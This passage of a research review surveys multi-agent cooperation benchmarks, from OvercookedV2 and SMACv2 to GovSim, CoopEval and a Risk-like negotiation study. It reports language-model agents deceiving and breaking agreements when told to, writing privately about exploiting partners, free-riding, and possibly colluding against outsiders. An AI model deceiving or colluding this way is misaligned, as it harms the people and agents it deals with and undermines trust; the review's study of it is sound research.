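Some of the gap remains, since the retrained agents scored 269 in self-play on Coordination Ring and 184 on Counter Circuit. Still, most of the apparent coordination problem came from a lack of varied experience. This casts doubt on methods tested only in Overcooked, because they may have succeeded there by exposing agents to more situations.

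OvercookedV2 makes three main changes. Cooks see only a limited area around them, their starting positions can vary, and they must cook a randomly chosen recipe that only some of them can see. A cook who knows the recipe therefore has to convey it to a partner who doesn't. The new kitchens allow this in different ways:

- In "grounded coordination", a cook can pay a small cost to press a button that reveals the recipe.
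- In "test-time protocol formation", there is no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can settle on a signal during the game.
- In "demo cook", there is neither a button nor feedback, and a cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses.

No method that Gessler and colleagues tried solved these kitchens. Self-play agents invented private signals, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter, and then delivered the wrong dishes when a new partner didn't understand them. Agents lost points for wrong dishes, so many cross-play scores were negative. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the field needed new algorithms that could adapt during play.

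Twenty months later, Chirra and colleagues used general-purpose coding agents to beat every earlier method. They gave language models the rules, two hours and a place to test their programs, but no access to the internet or the game's source code. Each run started with a differently worded prompt and had no access to the programs or results of other runs. The finished program played without calling the language model. The table gives cross-play scores for one kitchen of each type.

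| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | −55 | 46 | 137 |
| Test-time protocol, simple | −81 | 6 | 155 |
| Demo cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 191 |

The coding agents probably didn't succeed by remembering the benchmark, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens and the agents also did well in two newly designed ones. Programs written by different companies' models also worked together. All these models learned from overlapping bodies of human text, which may give them a shared sense of what an action means. People also rely on such a shared sense, so it is a legitimate way to coordinate, but agents trained from scratch don't have it. OvercookedV2 no longer supports the claim that coordination with strangers requires a new algorithm, but it still separates strong language models from weaker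 ones. In the wider test-time kitchen, even GPT-6 Astra dropped from 214 in self-play to 177 in cross-play.

### StarCraft: controlling a team

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) uses battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one soldier or vehicle with a limited view, and the team tries to defeat an army run by the game's built-in AI. The learning algorithm may use information about the whole battlefield during training, but afterwards each agent has to act on its own observations. Successful teams learn tactics such as concentrating fire on one enemy at a time, or luring enemies into a chase while staying out of reach.

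Most of the popular maps had become too easy by 2021, but Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, found a more basic problem: agents could learn good policies on all but four maps without seeing allies or enemies. These agents received only the time step and their own identity number, so all they could learn was a schedule of actions. They generally did worse than agents with normal vision, but did equally well on several maps.

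Memorised actions worked on SMAC because every battle on a given map began with the same units in the same places. Limited vision hardly mattered because the agents' fields of view were large and teammates mostly saw the same things. A high win rate was therefore weak evidence that agents could respond to each other, let alone share information.

SMACv2 randomises the starting positions and the mix of units before each battle, and gives each type of unit more realistic sight and attack ranges. Agents that saw only the time step and their identity no longer learned a good policy on any map. Agents with normal vision also found it harder, and their win rates were very low when 20 units faced 23. An optional mode makes communication matter more by guaranteeing that only the first agent to spot an enemy will keep seeing it. In the hardest setting, its teammates can never see that enemy and have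 to work out the danger from the first agent's behaviour. Standard algorithms struggled to achieve modest results in that setting, although they came close to winning consistently on some maps when all agents could see the enemies.

These SMACv2 results are four years old and come from training runs of ten million steps, after which one of the main algorithms was still improving on several maps. They are best read as a minimum for what agents can achieve in 2026. Chirra and colleagues didn't test their coding agents on SMACv2. In both versions of the benchmark, all team members have the same goal and usually train together, so it measures joint control but not trust, bargaining or cooperation with strangers. Better maps can't remove this limitation.

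### Diplomacy: alliances without enforcement

Diplomacy has seven players, each commanding a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. An army usually needs another's support to advance, so players depend on allies, but the rules don't enforce promises. A player wins outright by capturing 18 of the 34 supply centres, the locations that sustain armies and fleets. An agent must propose plans, judge whom to trust and anticipate betrayal. In 2022, Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning algorithm, ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game in an online league.

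Standard Diplomacy is a flawed measure of cooperation because one player's victory is everyone else's defeat. An agent can score well by building an alliance and breaking it at the best moment, so the result alone doesn't distinguish a good partner from a good manipulator.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) changes the players' goal, which makes the game a social dilemma with negotiation. Each year, a player earns one welfare point for every supply centre that isn't supporting a military unit. A country with five centres and two units earns three points, and would earn five if it disbanded both. Players try to accumulate points over a fixed number of years. All seven can do well by disarming together, but a country that disarms alone is an easy target.

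In the paper's experiments, agents built on language models including GPT-4 reached high total welfare when playing with copies of themselves, and welfare tended to be higher when they communicated more. However, they were vulnerable to players who set out to exploit them. Germany was the exploiter in one game, and France and Russia were the exploiters in another. Self-play scores alone would not have revealed this weakness. The experiments used models from 2023, so they are poor evidence of how easily current ones can be exploited.

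### Melting Pot: mixed motives and unfamiliar company

DeepMind's Melting Pot covers a wider range of situations than any of the games above. Some of its games, called substrates, involve pure competition or pure common interest, but most involve mixed motives. The 2021 version had 21 substrates and about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* expanded this to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, and let players in the same game have different roles, with different observations and actions.

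Each scenario in the suite combines a substrate with a background population of bots. A developer first trains a group of agents, the "focal population", in the substrate. The evaluator then gives these agents some of the places in the game and fills the rest with unfamiliar bots. The developer doesn't know the mix in advance. The group plays without further training, and the evaluator averages only the focal agents' rewards.

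If $F$ is the set of places that focal agents occupy, $m$ is the number of those places and $R_i$ is the total reward of the player in place $i$, the score before rescaling is

$$\bar{R}_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in F} R_i$$

A scenario is in "resident mode" when focal agents are in the majority, which tests whether their cooperation survives a few newcomers. It is in "visitor mode" when they are in the minority, which often tests whether they can fit in with local customs. In one visitor scenario, sixteen players grow berries that ripen faster if most of the field has the same colour. The four focal agents prefer red berries, but the twelve bots all plant green, so the focal agents do best to accept green.

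The 2021 version also had a "universalization" test, which filled every place with copies of a single focal agent to expose agents that succeed only because others do a different job. In a game about running two chemical reactions, one algorithm's agents did well in their usual group but badly among their own copies, because some had specialised and depended on others to do the rest.

DeepMind's researchers trained many of the background bots by rewarding them for in-game events, such as eating an apple or zapping another player, and sometimes used a short program to combine several learned behaviours. One bot cleans a shared river only if others are cleaning it. For the berry game, the researchers chose bots from a larger set for their tendency to plant green berries. Each new set of bots turns an existing map into a new test, so the researchers could build many tests without designing a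 new game for each.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* reported the first results, which showed that rewarding agents for the group's success can help or hurt, depending on the game. The paper compared agents trained on their own rewards with "prosocial" agents trained on the group's average reward. In a version of the Stag Hunt, some prosocial agents did as well as selfish ones in training but came closer to random play in the test scenarios, because they had only met cooperators and had no defence against defectors. In Clean Up, where apples don't grow unless somebody cleans the river, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

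In the 2022 tests, a simple actor-critic algorithm came first on average, after coming last of three in 2021. The researchers attribute this mainly to a module they added to it for handling rewards of very different sizes, which one of the other algorithms already had. The ranking of general approaches therefore seems to have depended on an implementation detail. All the algorithms still performed close to random in several groups of substrates, including shared cooking.

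The published scores need care for two reasons. First, the researchers rescale them so that the worst agent, usually one that plays at random, gets 0 and the best, usually an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario, gets 1. In Coins, where players can hurt each other by taking the wrong coins, random play earns a large negative total. If random play earns −100 and the best agent earns 5, an agent that never cooperates and earns 0 gets a rescaled score of 100/105, or about 0.95. The actual results were close to this, and every tested algorithm appeared to do well in Coins although none had learned to cooperate. Second, in some other scenarios the exploiter did no better than random play, so the top of the scale meant little.

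Second, the main score leaves out the bots' losses, so a focal agent that tricks generous bots can score higher than one that treats them fairly. The designers suggest also reporting the bots' average reward and how equally they share it. Both measures should be standard in research on cooperation.

Researchers still use the suite, though not always with its original protocol. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) describes training agents on five substrates and testing them on a sixth. This tests adaptation to a new game as well as to new partners, so the scores aren't comparable with DeepMind's. The suite's hardware demands are another obstacle. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts them at over 1,000 processors and notes that DeepMind never released its implementations of the baseline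 algorithms.

### Common interfaces and faster simulators

PettingZoo gives many multi-agent games the same small set of commands for observing, acting and collecting rewards, so researchers don't have to rewrite their learning program for each game. OpenSpiel, a DeepMind library from 2019, does something similar for a collection that leans towards board games, card games and the classic games of game theory. Both make it easier to test one algorithm on many games, but neither offers much for studying social dilemmas. Guo and colleagues note that OpenSpiel includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and PettingZoo includes Stag Hunt and Chicken, but that there is no standard test procedure for dilemmas that unfold over many steps.

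Traditionally, the game runs on a computer's main processor while the agents' neural networks train on a graphics processor, and moving data between the two at every step slows training. JAX, a Google programming library, lets researchers run thousands of copies of the game at once on the graphics processor as well. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) rewrote games including Hanabi and Overcooked this way in *JaxMARL*, and Guo and colleagues did the same for nine social dilemmas, mainly from Melting Pot. The table gives approximate steps per second with agents that act at random.

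| Game | Original, one copy | JAX, one copy | JAX, many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | 2,100 | 1,400 | 5 million |
| Overcooked | 1,900 | 3,600 | 17 million |
| StarCraft (one map) | 83 | 540 | 2.7 million |
| Coins | 12,000 | 2,000 | 3.4 million |
| Clean Up | 2,700 | 1,100 | 610,000 |

"Many copies" means 10,000 in the first three rows and 4,096 in the last two. A single copy of Hanabi, Coins or Clean Up runs slower than the original, so nearly all of the speedup comes from running games in parallel.

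Training speeds up less than the simulation itself, because the neural networks also take time to learn. A single training run in JaxMARL was about 14 times faster than with existing tools on a simple test game, and up to 31 times faster on its StarCraft substitute. The largest gains come from doing many independent training runs at once. Rutherford and colleagues completed 1,024 runs of QMIX on a simple game in 198 seconds, while an older library took 70 minutes to complete one. In SocialJax, a billion steps of Coins take under three hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours in Melting Pot 2.0, depending on the training software.

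Faster training makes better statistics practical. Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten training runs per algorithm, which was difficult when one run could occupy a machine for days. With JaxMARL, one PPO run takes about a minute in Overcooked and ten minutes in the StarCraft substitute, so a university group can do even hundreds of runs. Hanabi is still slow, at about 450 minutes per run, or 75 hours for ten runs in sequence.

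Faster versions of a game don't always match the original. JaxMARL's Hanabi reproduces the original's states and scores exactly in 10,000 recorded games, so researchers can compare results across the two. Its StarCraft substitute, SMAX, has different opponents and simpler physics. SocialJax replaces Melting Pot's images with grids of numbers and changes the maps. Scores from SMAX and SocialJax therefore can't be compared directly with scores from the originals.

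Guo and colleagues used the extra speed to examine how much agents need to care about each other. In their experiment, each agent kept a share $s$ of its reward $r_i$ and divided the rest equally among the other $n-1$ agents:

$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

They varied $s$, which set how much another agent's point was worth to an agent relative to one of its own. The table gives average returns in Clean Up and in the open version of Commons Harvest, where a patch never regrows once all its apples are picked, as in Perolat and colleagues' apple game.

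| Value of another agent's point | Clean Up | Commons Harvest: Open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 970 | 420 |

Selfish agents earn nothing in Clean Up because nobody cleans the river. Sharing all rewards helps, but sharing half works better. Guo and colleagues suggest that when all rewards are pooled, an agent can't easily tell which of its actions earned rewards, and may collect its share without working. The results for half and three-quarter sharing vary a lot between runs, so the exact optimum is uncertain. In Commons Harvest, agents need nearly full sharing before they all hold back, because a single greedy agent can take the last apple from a patch. The best degree of altruism therefore depends on the game, so conclusions from one game may not hold in others.

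### Dilemmas with hidden rules

Melting Pot and SocialJax vary the players or the setting, but the rules of each game stay fixed, so agents can learn them thoroughly before they face a dilemma. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage. In its version of Clean Up, agents have to discover which combinations of tools clean which kinds of waste. There are 16 ordered pairs of tools, and the game assigns seven cleaning effects to seven different pairs, which gives 16!/9! = 57,657,600 possible sets of rules. In its version of Commons Harvest, an apple's value and how fast it grows back depend on its colour and ripeness, and agents have to discover how. The rules stay the same for five rounds, and agents can carry notes from one round to the next.

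Guo and colleagues tested eight language models in teams of five identical agents. Almost all the models improved between the first and second rounds of the cleaning game, and Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games. But learning the rules didn't reliably lead to cooperation. Fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning, and every team eventually destroyed the apple supply in the harvest game, even though the strongest model had described the dilemma in its notes. In mixed teams, one cooperative agent could keep the river clean to its own detriment, but it couldn't preserve the apple supply.

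The experiment used only three sets of rules per game. Agents couldn't send each other messages, so they couldn't agree on a limit or warn an agent that was taking too much. The results are good evidence that current models can understand a shared-resource problem and still fail to solve it when they can't communicate.

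## Which environments test cooperation between language-model agents?

A language-model agent plays from a written description of the game, so the wording of that description becomes part of the environment. Language also lets these agents do things that are hard to build into a grid world, such as making promises, drafting contracts and lying.

### How a language model plays

A program runs the game and calls the model whenever its agent has to act. The prompt gives the rules, the agent's goal, what the agent can currently see and the legal actions. The program then extracts a move from the model's text reply.

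CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, instructs each model to maximise its own points and lists the payoffs. To stop models from reciting what they have read about famous games, the prompts call the actions "A0" and "A1" and never name the game. This works only partly, since in one published answer Gemini 3 Flash identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs alone. Each answer ends with a percentage for every action, such as 0% for A0 and 100% for A1, and the program draws the move with those odds, because language models are bad at acting randomly even when they have worked out the right odds.

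A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the program must also supply its memory. In CoopEval's repeated games, the prompt lists the last three rounds. In the conquest game from *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the prompt contains everything the agent has observed so far, including its private conversations and the reasons it gave for its earlier moves. Two agents built on the same model can therefore behave differently if one is given a longer record.

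The prompt in *Cooperate to Compete* calls the action that opens a negotiation "collude", and a more neutral word might lead agents to bargain differently.

### Concordia: a language model as referee

In CoopEval, an agent picks from a fixed list of actions. Concordia, a Google DeepMind library from 2023, instead lets the agent write what it wants to do in ordinary language. A program built around a language model then determines what happens. This program is called the "game master", after the storyteller in role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons.

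*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) describes the loop in which an agent receives observations and writes an action, and the game master turns the action into a statement of what happened, then sends new observations to the agents. For example, suppose Alice writes that she will lend Bob five coins if he mends her roof. The game master might record that she makes the offer, and tell Bob about it but not Carol, who is elsewhere. Ordinary code can keep count of Alice's coins so she can't lend money she doesn't have. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), the paper that introduced Concordia, describes an example location module that holds the full state ("Alice is at the pub; Bob is at the gas station") but shows each player only their own position.

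Version 2.0 rebuilt the library so that designers assemble the game master from interchangeable parts, as they do the players. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) calls each player or game master an "entity", which is a named container. Its "components" supply everything else, such as memory, goals or a planning routine. When an entity has to act, its context components each contribute information, and a single acting component turns that information into an action. If an agent keeps failing at negotiation, a researcher can replace only its planning component and see whether the failure goes away.

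Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia*, a copy of the project's release notes, dates version 2.0 to 4 July 2025 and lists separate engines for turn-based and simultaneous play among its additions. The choice of engine can change the game, because the second player in a turn-based Prisoner's Dilemma can see whether the first has defected. Version 2.0 also lets researchers save a simulation after each turn and restart it from that point, so they can test several agents from the same situation.

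The game master makes Concordia flexible but its results harder to compare. If one model treats a vague promise as a binding deal and another doesn't, changing the game master's model changes the rules. Designers can limit this by writing more of the rules in code, and Vezhnevets and colleagues describe game masters ranging from free storytellers to ones that stay close to hard-coded limits. Version 2.1 moved in this direction by replacing several model calls with simple text editing. But code can also have bugs. A November 2024 release, during the season of the public contest that used Concordia, fixed one that had stopped some players from seeing outcomes at certain steps. Reports of Concordia scores therefore need to include the library version and the game master's model.

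### GovSim: sharing a stock of fish

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduces GovSim, which tests whether language models can share a resource without destroying it. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and can then discuss it. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls too low, the fishery collapses.

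If the stock is $h$ and the agents catch $H$ in total, next month's stock is

$$h' = \min\big(100,\ 2(h - H)\big)$$

The stock holds steady as long as the agents catch no more than half of it, so each of the five can take $h/10$, or 10 tonnes when the lake is full at 100. If each takes 12 instead, the remaining 40 tonnes double to 80, and the loss may not look serious. If they take 12 each again, 20 tonnes remain and double to 40. In the third month they try to catch 60 tonnes from a lake that holds 40, and the fishery collapses. It also collapses if four agents take 10 tonnes each month and one takes 20, so restraint by most of the group isn't enough. Agents who notice the problem after the first month can still repair it by taking 6 tonnes each, which leaves 50 tonnes to double back to 100.

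In GovSim's 2024 tests, all but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best survival rate was below 54%. Piatti and colleagues found that communication was critical when agents succeeded. This fits the results from OpenSocialJax, where much newer models couldn't send messages and every team destroyed its apple supply. However, the two games differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. GovSim's survival rates also come from models that are now two years old.

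### CoopEval: changing the rules around a dilemma

GovSim compares models under one set of rules, while CoopEval, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, mainly compares different sets of rules. CoopEval uses the same six models throughout: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. "Reasoning" here means the model has been trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

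The models play four social dilemmas. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, there is a three-player public goods game, in which contributions grow by half and everyone shares them equally. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the one who undercuts the other gains at the other's expense. In the Trust Game, an investor decides how much to entrust to a partner, who can share the proceeds or keep them. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. They tested each dilemma alone and then with one of four mechanisms:

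- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. A richer version also includes the records of the partner's earlier partners, and of their partners.
- **Mediation.** Players may hand their decision to a mediator, whose published plan depends on how many of them do so.
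- **Contracting.** Players agree on payments to each other that depend on what each one does.

The models write the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposes one, all of them vote, and the players use the winner. A contract takes effect only if everyone signs it.

A contract can remove the dilemma completely. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, and suppose both players sign a contract under which a defector pays a cooperator 3 points:

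| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent now gets 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. If the partner defects, it gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases, and any payment above 2 would have the same effect. The contract adds no points, since the two agents' scores still total 5 when only one defects.

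A mediator can achieve nearly as much without payments. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 3. If one defects instead of delegating, the mediator defects for the other, and the player who didn't delegate gets 1. Delegating is never worse than defecting, even if the other player doesn't delegate.

### What the theorem guarantees

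Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers all four families of mechanism. It uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, this also holds from every later point in the game, including points the players don't expect to reach, which rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out.

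Let $s^*$ be a Nash equilibrium of a game, and let $a$ be a combination of actions that every player strictly prefers, so that

$$u_i(a) > u_i(s^*) \quad \text{for every player } i$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. Then the players can obtain the payoffs of $a$ in a subgame perfect equilibrium under mediation or contracting. They can also do so under repetition or the richer form of reputation, provided that another round is likely enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $s^*$ is mutual defection and $a$ is mutual cooperation.

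The proof uses a version of the grim trigger strategy for each mechanism, with $s^*$ as the punishment. Under repetition, a player who deviates from $a$ gains once but loses $u_i(a) - u_i(s^*)$ in every later round. CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma pays each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Cooperation holds in this game when the chance of another round is at least 50%, and 80% is well above that threshold. Under mediation and contracting, the players propose and accept the right mediator or contract, and fall back on $s^*$ if a different one is chosen.

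The theorem shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, because a player gains nothing by being the only one willing to cooperate, delegate or sign. The guarantee is also somewhat weaker for the games the models played, because the models received a record of only the last three rounds. The paper proves a Nash equilibrium for such truncated records, but not a subgame perfect one.

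### Which mechanisms worked?

The table gives average normalised scores, where 0 corresponds to universal defection and 1 to universal cooperation. The scores for individual games are rescaled from the paper's payoffs. The last column gives the average after a simulated selection process, explained below.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | All four | After selection |
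|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation (longer record) | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

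All the mechanisms helped overall, but by very different amounts. Contracting did best on average, largely because it did almost twice as well as mediation in the public goods game. Repetition beat both in the Trust Game. The margins of error overlap for repetition and mediation, and for the two forms of reputation, so the order within each pair is uncertain, but contracting clearly did better than reputation.

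In a Cooperative AI Foundation post, Tewolde suggests that the difference may come from how easily a model can see what a mechanism changes. A contract states the new incentives explicitly, while reputation requires an agent to interpret a history to predict its partner's next move, then decide how to respond. The models' written reasoning supports this, since 58% of it under reputation mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions, far more than under any other mechanism.

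Other evidence suggests that the models weren't using reputation as the theory assumes. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the simpler record, their average payoff also fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. It should have risen, because a reputation is worth more when the game is likely to continue.

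The average score also doesn't show which agents gained. Contracts move points between players, so one agent can earn more than it would if everyone cooperated. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracting, while Claude averaged 0.56 with a very wide margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

The selection results come from a calculation that simulates competition between AI products. It starts with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, shifts share towards those that earn more against the current population. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated regularly, and the average fell further. With repetition, mediation or contracting, selection favoured the models that cooperated well, and the average rose to almost 1. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen fell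 from second-best earner to second from last because the agents it had been profiting from disappeared. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run this calculation for reputation because its scores don't come from fixed match-ups.

This is encouraging for designers of agent marketplaces, but the calculation only covers six existing models and can't introduce a new agent built to exploit the mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built and fine-tuned agents to future work. They also stress that they tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. Mediation and contracting may have succeeded because of their proposal and voting stages, and reputation might work better if agents could first agree on what counts as bad behaviour. All the games are short and abstract, and in many real settings nobody can enforce a payment or even transfer what matters. The mechanisms could also help agents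 collude against outsiders.

### Do models that reason more cooperate less?

A Cooperative AI Foundation post describes two 2025 papers on reasoning and cooperation. Li and Shirado observed that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models become free-riders in repeated public goods games.

In CoopEval, however, all the recent models defected almost every time when there was no mechanism, including Gemini without reasoning and Qwen, which isn't a reasoning model. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all models partly on the written reasoning of earlier ones, which would make models without reasoning behave more like those with it. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points in a game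 played once, where defecting is the right answer, so the results don't show that recent models are selfish by disposition. The same models cooperated much more once a mechanism made cooperation worthwhile, and Gemini did about equally well with and without reasoning.

Another possible problem is that agents don't convey their reasoning to their partners. *M3-BENCH* compares 11 language models with 50 people across 24 games, from single choices between two players to group dilemmas and games with hidden roles. Each game has a silent version and one in which players can talk. The benchmark scores what players do, and a language model scores the reasons they give for their moves and the messages they send. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the hardest level, where players have private information.

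| Player | Actions | Stated reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5 pro (reasoning) | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale (reasoning) | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

The reasoning models produced the best explanations and some of the worst messages, a pattern the paper calls "overthink-undercommunicate". People earned lower scores for their actions than the best models, but their actions, reasons and messages matched each other more closely. A cooperation rate alone would not show these differences, or show that an agent behaving well for several rounds was writing privately that it planned to exploit its partner later.

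These scores depend heavily on the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which was also one of the 11 models tested. The paper reports that its conclusions held with a different judge and agreed with human ratings. A model's written reasons may also differ from what produced its choice, so the middle column measures how good an explanation looks.

### Cooperating with a copy

Two agents running on the same model might cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Each could reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so cooperating will probably lead to mutual cooperation. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because an agent's choice is evidence about its partner's, but not under causal decision theory, because the choice doesn't cause the partner to do anything.

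*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) measures how language models' cooperation changes with how similar they are told they are to the other player. Nine models were each given a similarity figure from 0% to 100% and then played a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of them always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level.

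The study includes a formal model of this behaviour. Suppose both agents plan to cooperate, and one considers defecting. With probability $b$ its partner makes the same switch, and otherwise the partner sticks to cooperation. With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, defecting is worth

$$b \times 1 + (1-b) \times 5 = 5 - 4b$$

on average, while staying with cooperation is worth 3. Cooperation is therefore better when $b$ exceeds 1/2. At $b = 0$ the model reduces to ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at $b = 1$ identical agents choose whatever is best for all of them when they act alike. Most of the tested models wanted somewhat more similarity than the formula requires.

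The models were much worse at judging whether the score meant anything. Kundu and colleagues told them that it came from one of ten tests, which ranged from moral dilemmas to comparing random coin tosses. The choice of test barely affected the results. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random tests as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random test gave a score of 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Someone could exploit such an agent by making up a high score.

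The researchers then calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to four of the tests and had the models play each other. Scores based on moral questions recovered about 73% of the possible gain from cooperation, while scores based on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, recovered under 2% because the models' answers differed so much. When models instead rated each other's similarity from written answers or explanations, their ratings recovered 40% to 80%.

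Kundu and colleagues place the best of these methods alongside contracting at the top of CoopEval's ranking, but they appear to compare scores from the Prisoner's Dilemma with CoopEval's averages over four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, mediation and contracting scored 0.83 and 0.84, so the best similarity method would come third. The two studies also used different models, which makes any exact ranking doubtful.

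### Bargaining against people

In *Cooperate to Compete*, four players fight over a map of 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two specific regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player can open one private negotiation of up to eight messages and can send troops to help a rival. Deals are not binding, and the first player to reach its goal wins. O'Neill and colleagues based the game on *Risk* but simplified the map so that results depend more on negotiation and less on spatial planning.

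Forty people from one university played 82 games, with one person against three AI agents in each game. The researchers then replayed the games from the same starting positions with an AI agent in the person's place. In one set of replays, that agent was drawn at random from six models. In the other, it was always Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | People | Mix of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
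| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that led to a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People drove harder bargains than the AI agents. They walked away more often and hardly ever promised troops, yet received slightly more promises of troops. One passage of the paper gives their rate of closing deals as 83.5%, which is still well below the agents' rate. The paper's summary also calls people "significantly less reliable partners", but this holds only against Gemini. When people are compared with the mix of six models, a difference as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 43% of the time.

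O'Neill and colleagues tested what helps an agent win by changing one agent's instructions and leaving its opponents unchanged. Over 162 starting positions, an agent with ordinary instructions won 22.2% of games, but only 12.3% without negotiation. Telling the agent to ask for more in negotiations raised its win rate to 30.9%, as did telling it to seek troops from its rivals.

The largest gain came from telling the agent to deceive others when necessary. It then won 32.7% of games, misled its partner in 83% of negotiations instead of 21%, and kept 62% of its agreements instead of 71%. Because the game has a single winner, its win rate has the same flaw as a Diplomacy score, which is that training agents to raise it could make them better liars. The rate of kept agreements better shows how an agent treats its partners. A program checks each agreement against later moves, so this measure doesn't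 depend on a language model's judgement of who was lying.

The study measured these gains only against other AI agents, which accepted most offers unchanged. People haggled more and might be harder to fool. O'Neill and colleagues plan to release their code and the games between AI agents, and to withhold the games involving people to protect the participants' privacy. Other groups will have to recruit their own players to check the comparison with people.

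## Can a testbed predict what deployed agents will do?

Most of the environments described so far have a handful of players and short games. Agents that buy, sell and negotiate for real companies will deal with many more partners, over months, using tools that change things outside the game. Funders now want testbeds closer to those conditions. In June 2026, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and the UK research agency ARIA launched a joint call for proposals. It describes testbeds as the first major bottleneck, because without them it is hard to evaluate or compare work on the call's other topics. The call says testbeds should be:

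- scalable to a realistic number of agents with a suitable variety of tools and knowledge;
- high-fidelity, capturing how frontier agents behave instead of a rough abstraction;
- externally valid, so that researchers can say under which deployment conditions to trust the conclusions;
- safe and secure, so that researchers can study dangerous group behaviour without letting it loose;
- reproducible, so that researchers can compare methods.

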